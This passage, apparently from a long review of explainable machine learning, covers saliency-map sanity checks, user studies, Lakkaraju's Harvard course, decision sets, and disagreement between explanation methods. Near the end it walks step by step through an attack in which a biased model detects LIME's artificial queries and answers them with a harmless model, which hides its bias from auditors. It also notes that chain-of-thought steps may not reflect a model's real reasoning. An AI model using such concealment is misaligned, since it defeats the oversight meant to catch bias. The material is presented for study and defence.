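They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues point out that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

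*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments in which the result depends on the task. When the images contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for a trained network differed from those for a random one. The task probably matters because a picture of a single object leaves a map little else to outline. Failing the original test therefore does not make a method useless for every task. But someone looking at one photograph and one map still cannot tell whether the outline comes from the network or the photograph.

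Faithfulness on ordinary inputs is no guarantee either, since Lakkaraju and colleagues warn that post hoc explanations can be easy to manipulate.

### Whether explanations help people

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to play quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with a model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers had planted faults in some of the models. The median ratings for three of the models were as follows.

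| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on a misleading cue | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, but mainly because they saw that it named the wrong breeds. With the misleading cue, most noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but some recommended the model anyway.

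Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dogs may have shaped the result, since people can often judge a breed for themselves. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) supports this. A program given only the photographs and predictions detected the labelling fault with more than 95 per cent accuracy, so the maps could add almost nothing. The dog study is better evidence about the misleading cue, because there the maps did contain useful information. In a larger follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), only some of the 200 participants were warned that such cues might be present. The paper reached the cautious conclusion stated in its title.

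The house-price study involved more people and a simpler model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used two or eight features, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. Its predictions were the same in all four versions, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

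People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely than people given the eight-feature black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last test case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who could not.

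Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people. In the fourth experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the difference almost disappeared. The participants were online workers, not estate agents, so the result may not apply to experts.

Lakkaraju and colleagues list this study among the difficulties of using explanations, but it is at least as much a problem for Rudin. The participants read a short linear model directly, so even users of a readable model may overlook its mistakes. A misleading explanation can also do harm by raising people's trust in a model that does not deserve it.

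### User studies in 2025 and 2026

In 2020 Lakkaraju and colleagues described the evidence that explanations are useful as mixed. It is still mixed, but newer work gives a better idea of when they help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, whose signs few people know, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, which is easy to do unaided, and explanations made little difference. The proposed reason is that the explanations in the second experiment gave people almost no information they could not already see.

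Catching a system's mistakes remains difficult. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language made people more willing to agree with advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. People followed correct advice 69.9 per cent of the time without an explanation and 74.6 per cent with one. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

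People may do better with the underlying evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants, who overwhelmingly named the evidence as their most useful source, whether or not the AI was right. Those who said they relied more on the AI also tended to say they used its explanations more, but these self-reports don't establish that the explanations caused the reliance.

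Several other studies measured trust. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), the average trust score was 3.99 with full explanations and 3.41 with little or no explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model raised both trust and the feeling of understanding. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

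Some of the more encouraging figures come from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies and no significant change in four. In one of these studies, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad maps, but that comparison cannot separate the benefit of the maps from that of the AI's predictions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) deals with this problem by revealing information in stages, so that researchers can measure what the explanation adds to the prediction. A broader review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations had mixed effects, that clinicians performed substantially worse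 when the AI was wrong, and that they often could not recognise its errors.

Lakkaraju and colleagues ended the tutorial by advising anyone introducing a new explanation method to state who it is for and what it will enable those people to do or understand. They also recommended describing the method's limitations and vulnerabilities, basing claims about explainability on measurements rather than anecdotes, and running rigorous user studies, preferably with the people who will use the method.

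## The Harvard course on interpretability and explainability

At Harvard, Lakkaraju teaches the material of the NeurIPS tutorial over a whole term. In her CV, she dates the course from 2019 and describes it as the first full course on the subject, a claim that would be hard to verify. The course began as CS282BR, "Interpretability and Explainability", one of Harvard's topics courses in machine learning. By spring 2023 its title was "Explainable Artificial Intelligence: From Simple Predictors to Complex Generative Models", and its staff included Jiaqi Ma and Suraj Srinivas, two postdocs in her group.

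The course is last known to have run in spring 2023. Lakkaraju's 2025 CV gives its dates as "2019 - Present", and Harvard SEAS still lists it, renumbered CS2821r, among the courses that count towards a computer science degree. But that list does not show when courses run, and Harvard SEAS's *Course Listing* for autumn 2024 and spring 2025 has neither CS2821r nor any other computer science course taught by Lakkaraju. In December 2025 the course site still had the 2023 syllabus, so any later revision is not public. Harvard was still teaching the subject in autumn 2024, when Finale Doshi-Velez taught a course on properties of explanations that a computer can measure, such as faithfulness and stability. Measuring these properties may rule out poor methods without expensive user studies.

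### What changed between the two versions

Zhuanzhi's *Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, an undated post on a Chinese website, reproduces a course description, probably from the first version of the course. The post doesn't mention Harvard or Lakkaraju, but whole phrases from it reappear in Harvard University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

| | Early description | Spring 2023 |
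|---|---|---|
| Aim | Decision makers understand a model and consequently trust it | People can judge if, when and how much to rely on a model |
| Methods named | Interpretable models, counterfactual explanations, saliency maps | Interpretable models, feature attributions, counterfactual explanations, mechanistic interpretability |
| Related subjects | Causality, debugging, fairness | Fairness, robustness, privacy |
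| Large generative models | None | Language models such as GPT-3, image generators such as DALL-E 2 |

The new aim is an improvement because understanding a bad model should make people trust it less, and the early wording did not allow for that.

Of the 61 readings in the 2023 syllabus, 35 are dated 2020 or later. A few of those had circulated earlier as drafts, but most cannot have been in the 2019 course. All the readings on interpretable models, feature attributions and concepts are from 2019 or earlier, while all those on theory, privacy and fairness, and mechanistic interpretability are from 2020 or later.

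Lakkaraju co-authored 12 of the 61 readings. Nine of these are in the three weeks on the pitfalls of attributions, on recourse, and on privacy and fairness. The pitfalls week also includes Rudin's article against explaining black boxes.

### The thirteen weeks

Week 1 of the course covers when people need to understand a model. In her slides for a one-day course, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Lakkaraju says that people can usually use a system that recommends advertisements without understanding it, because its mistakes do little harm. Understanding matters more when nobody can write down everything the model should do. For example, no engineer can list every situation in which a self-driving car would be unsafe, so somebody has to inspect how the car's model makes decisions. Week 2 covers studies of users, including the house-price experiments, so students see how explanations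 fail before they learn to produce them.

Week 3 turns to interpretable models. Besides rules, it covers generalized additive models, which have the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n).$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $g$ puts the outcome on a suitable scale, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no prediction. Each $f$ is a curve that depends on one feature, so a doctor can see on a plot how age affects the predicted risk. In one of the week's readings, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues used such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia and found that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals treated them more intensively, so using the model to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous.

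Students learn LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods in week 4, then in week 5 study how these methods can fail and how the randomisation test can detect some of the failures.

Week 6 covers recourse, and two of its readings, both from Lakkaraju's group, are about advice that stops working. In the loan example from the previous section, an applicant who earned 5 thousand more reached the bank's threshold of 60 exactly. If the raise is only 4.9 thousand, or the bank moves the threshold to 61, the applicant fails again. Advice to earn 8 thousand more would still work in either case, but it is harder to follow.

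Week 7 moves from feature-based to concept-based explanations. Lakkaraju, in *Explainable Machine Learning*, uses the example of how much stripes matter when a network recognises a zebra. The method, TCAV, trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to distinguish pictures of stripes from random pictures. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary then represents "stripes". TCAV reports the share of zebra pictures whose zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. A drawback is that someone must first think of the concept and collect examples of it.

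Week 8 covers methods for tracing predictions back to training data. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how the error on a test case would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. They can help find mislabelled examples, but Lakkaraju warns in her one-day slides that the estimate may be imprecise for deep networks.

Week 9 covers theory and image generators, and week 10 covers conflicts between explanation and other goals. One reading shows that counterfactual explanations can help an outsider work out whether a person's record was in the training data. Another deals with the right to have one's data deleted. If a bank deletes one customer's record and retrains its model, the advice it gave other customers may no longer hold.

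The last three weeks cover large neural networks. Week 11 introduces mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out a network's internal computations. Its readings include Tracr, a tool that turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Researchers then know exactly what the network computes and can check whether their methods recover it. Ribeiro and colleagues had used the same idea to test LIME on classifiers whose important features they already knew. Week 12 covers language models, including chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The model may have reached its answer another way, even though these steps look like an explanation. Week 13 takes up similar questions about a chess program and image generators.

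The order makes sense for students who will work with tabular data, since the course introduces each new method with a problem that the previous ones left open. But it leaves little time for language models. The syllabus gives them one full week and mechanistic interpretability another.

### Interpretable decision sets

The week 3 readings include Lakkaraju's own *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016). A decision set is a collection of if-then rules, each of which can be read on its own. In the more common rule list, each rule after the first begins with an implicit "else", so the fifth rule applies only to people whom the first four don't cover, and a reader has to keep all four in mind to understand it.

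Suppose a clinic has records of 100 patients and wants to predict a lung disease. A small decision set might be:

- If the patient smokes and is over 50, predict disease.
- If the patient does not smoke, predict no disease.

The first rule covers 35 patients and is right about 30. The second covers 50 and is right about 45. The remaining 15 patients, who smoke and are 50 or younger, get a default prediction. A third rule could cover some of them:

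- If the patient smokes, is 50 or younger and has no cough, predict no disease.

This rule covers eight patients and is right about seven. Whether it is worth adding depends on how much the clinic values brevity. A simplified version of the method's score is

$$\text{score} = \text{patients classified correctly} - \text{patients classified wrongly} - \lambda \times \text{conditions},$$

counting only patients whom some rule covers. A condition is a single test such as "smokes", and $\lambda$ is the price of each one.

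| | Correct | Wrong | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 75 | 10 | 3 | 65 − 3λ |
| Three rules | 82 | 11 | 6 | 71 − 6λ |

The third rule adds six points of accuracy and three conditions, so it improves the score only if the clinic sets λ, the penalty for each condition, below 2. If λ is above 2, the shorter set scores higher, although it covers fewer patients.

The full method also penalises the number of rules and any overlap between them, because two rules that apply to the same patient may contradict each other. It rewards having at least one rule for each class, so that rare diseases are not left out. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the method adds and removes rules until the score stops improving, which guarantees at least two fifths of the best possible score. This guarantee is loose, and the method's test results are stronger evidence for it.

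In those tests, decision sets were about as accurate as leading machine learning methods and on average a third the size of the models produced by other rule-based methods. In a user study, people answered questions about decision sets faster and more accurately than questions about other rule-based models. Unlike the later house-price experiments, the study did not test whether people noticed a model's mistakes.

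### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Lakkaraju co-authored, is an additional reading for week 5. It examines how often methods such as LIME and SHAP disagree about the same prediction, and what their users do when this happens.

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. The sample is small and includes only people who already used these methods at work, so the figures do not describe data scientists in general.

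In the interviews, data scientists also explained what they mean by disagreement, and Krishna and colleagues turned those answers into measures. Most of these compare the top few features in two explanations. For example, LIME and SHAP might explain the same loan decision, each marking features that helped the applicant with a plus and those that hurt with a minus.

| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
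| 1 | Debt (−) | Income (+) |
| 2 | Income (+) | Debt (−) |
| 3 | Age (−) | Age (+) |

For these top three features, the measures give very different results.

| Measure | What has to match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The feature is in both lists | 3 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | The feature is in both lists with the same sign | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | The feature has the same position in both lists | 1 of 3 |
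| Signed rank agreement | Both the position and the sign are the same | 0 of 3 |

Two more measures compare only the order of features the user picks. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order, which is two of three here. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, and here it is 0.5. Which measure matters depends on the use. An engineer looking for relevant features might be satisfied with these two explanations, but a lawyer asking whether the bank held the applicant's age against them would get opposite answers.

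Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on four datasets: criminal records, credit records, news articles and photographs. On the criminal records, plain gradients and SmoothGrad ranked features similarly to each other, as did integrated gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by the input, but the two pairs differed strongly. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.9 when they scored the same patches, while gradient methods that scored single pixels agreed much less.

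Finally, they showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Many used rules of thumb, such as preferring SHAP for its theory or choosing whichever explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is more worrying, because someone who keeps only the explanations they expected is unlikely to notice when a model does something unexpected.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as SHAP scores and gradients do. A week 9 reading, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022), makes this idea precise by proving that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP and SmoothGrad, all approximate the model with a simpler function but differ in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. No method can be best for every neighbourhood, so a user has to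 decide which changes to the input matter before choosing a method. This is better advice than following intuition, but it assumes that the user knows which changes matter.

### The same material for other audiences

In 2021 Lakkaraju gave an invited tutorial at CHIL, a conference on machine learning and health. According to her abstract, titled *Explainable ML*, the tutorial covered the weaknesses of methods such as LIME and SHAP and two possible remedies. Slides with the same title on another Harvard course's website show step by step how to carry out the attack that Kumar and colleagues cited.

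1. The attacker has a biased model $f$, which might decide on race alone, and a harmless model $\psi$, which uses only features unrelated to race.
2. The attacker alters real records the way LIME does, labels the originals "real" and labels the altered copies "artificial" unless they are very close to a real record.
3. A detector learns to tell the two kinds apart.
4. The attacker releases a combined model, which uses $f$ on anything that looks real and $\psi$ on everything else.

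LIME mostly queries the combined model with artificial records, so its explanation describes the harmless model.

LIME also has a problem when nobody is attacking it. Because it samples at random, running it twice on the same input can give different scores, especially with only 25 altered copies instead of 250. One proposed remedy, BayesLIME, attaches an interval to each score to show how uncertain it is. The other, ROPE, looks for the explanation $E$ that attains

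$$\min_E \max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\delta}\bigl[\ell(E(x), f(x))\bigr],$$

where $f$ now stands for any black box, each $\delta$ is a plausible shift in the data, $p_\delta$ is the shifted data and $\ell$ measures the gap between explanation and model. ROPE therefore picks the explanation that does best in the worst plausible case. BayesLIME deals with random error but offers little protection against the attack, since more samples would only give a narrower interval around the wrong answer.

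In 2022 Lakkaraju taught a day-long workshop for the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and Stanford released the videos that November. The one-day slides match this format, though they may come from another occasion. Their timetable runs from nine to four, with 140 of the 300 minutes of lectures spent on evaluating explanations, analysing them and future research. The videos have had more than 90,000 views, according to Lakkaraju's home page, though a view may last only a few seconds.

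There is some direct evidence that other teachers have used her material. *Explainability in Machine Learning*, a lecture at the University of Idaho (Vakanski, 2020), credits Lakkaraju for one of its 92 slides and lists CS282BR among its references. The slide defines interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a person can understand. The definition comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose paper is a week 1 reading in the Harvard course. The lecture credits about twenty slides to Nevin Zhang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, so Lakkaraju's course was a minor source.

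Other courses also assign her research. The University of Maine's *COS 598* includes the decision-sets paper in a lecture on rule-based models. An autumn 2025 seminar assigned it too, near the end of a term spent mostly on mechanistic interpretability. Teachers evidently find the paper useful, but they could have discovered it without her course.

### Courses in 2025 and 2026

Several newer courses spend much more time on the internal workings of language models. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) begins with about ten sessions on methods, none with a reading on LIME or SHAP. Students start with probing, which trains a small classifier to test whether a network's activations contain particular information, such as whether a sentence is true. They then study circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a particular task, and sparse autoencoders. A sparse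 autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has one recognisable meaning.

Brown University's *Interpretability of Language Models* (2025) and the University of Maryland's *CMSC848R* (2025) have a similar focus. Other courses combine older and newer methods. *Interpretable and Explainable AI* (2026), for example, teaches SHAP and LIME alongside circuits. The University of Cambridge renamed its master's module *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence* for 2026–27, and the reading list includes a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. These are only a few courses, and some are designed to cover only language models, so they cannot show how common the change is.

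The Northeastern course still assigns the randomisation test, the house-price experiments and Rudin's article. Its session on sparse autoencoders pairs a paper on using them to extract features with one showing that they also find seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had raised the same objection to saliency maps.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), from Lakkaraju's group, connects three subjects that the 2023 syllabus taught weeks apart. Researchers can attribute a model's output to input features, training examples or internal components, using much the same methods for each: removing something, computing gradients or fitting a linear approximation. If the methods are this similar, a student who understands why LIME is unstable already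 knows something about the risks of attributing behaviour to a component.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), tested whether features found inside a language model can be used to change what it writes. They compared sparse autoencoders with probes and with "lenses", which translate intermediate activations into predicted words. Lenses worked best for simple changes, but results varied between features and models. The changes often made the text less coherent, and asking for them in the prompt tended to work better. This is a demanding test, since a feature can describe a computation accurately and still be of little use for controlling it.

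Anthropic, one of the companies most involved in this research, has since lowered its expectations of fully explaining a model's mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that this has proven difficult and that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better. The Northeastern course included a session on that approach, with an optional reading on whether such descriptions reveal anything that the model's input does not. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
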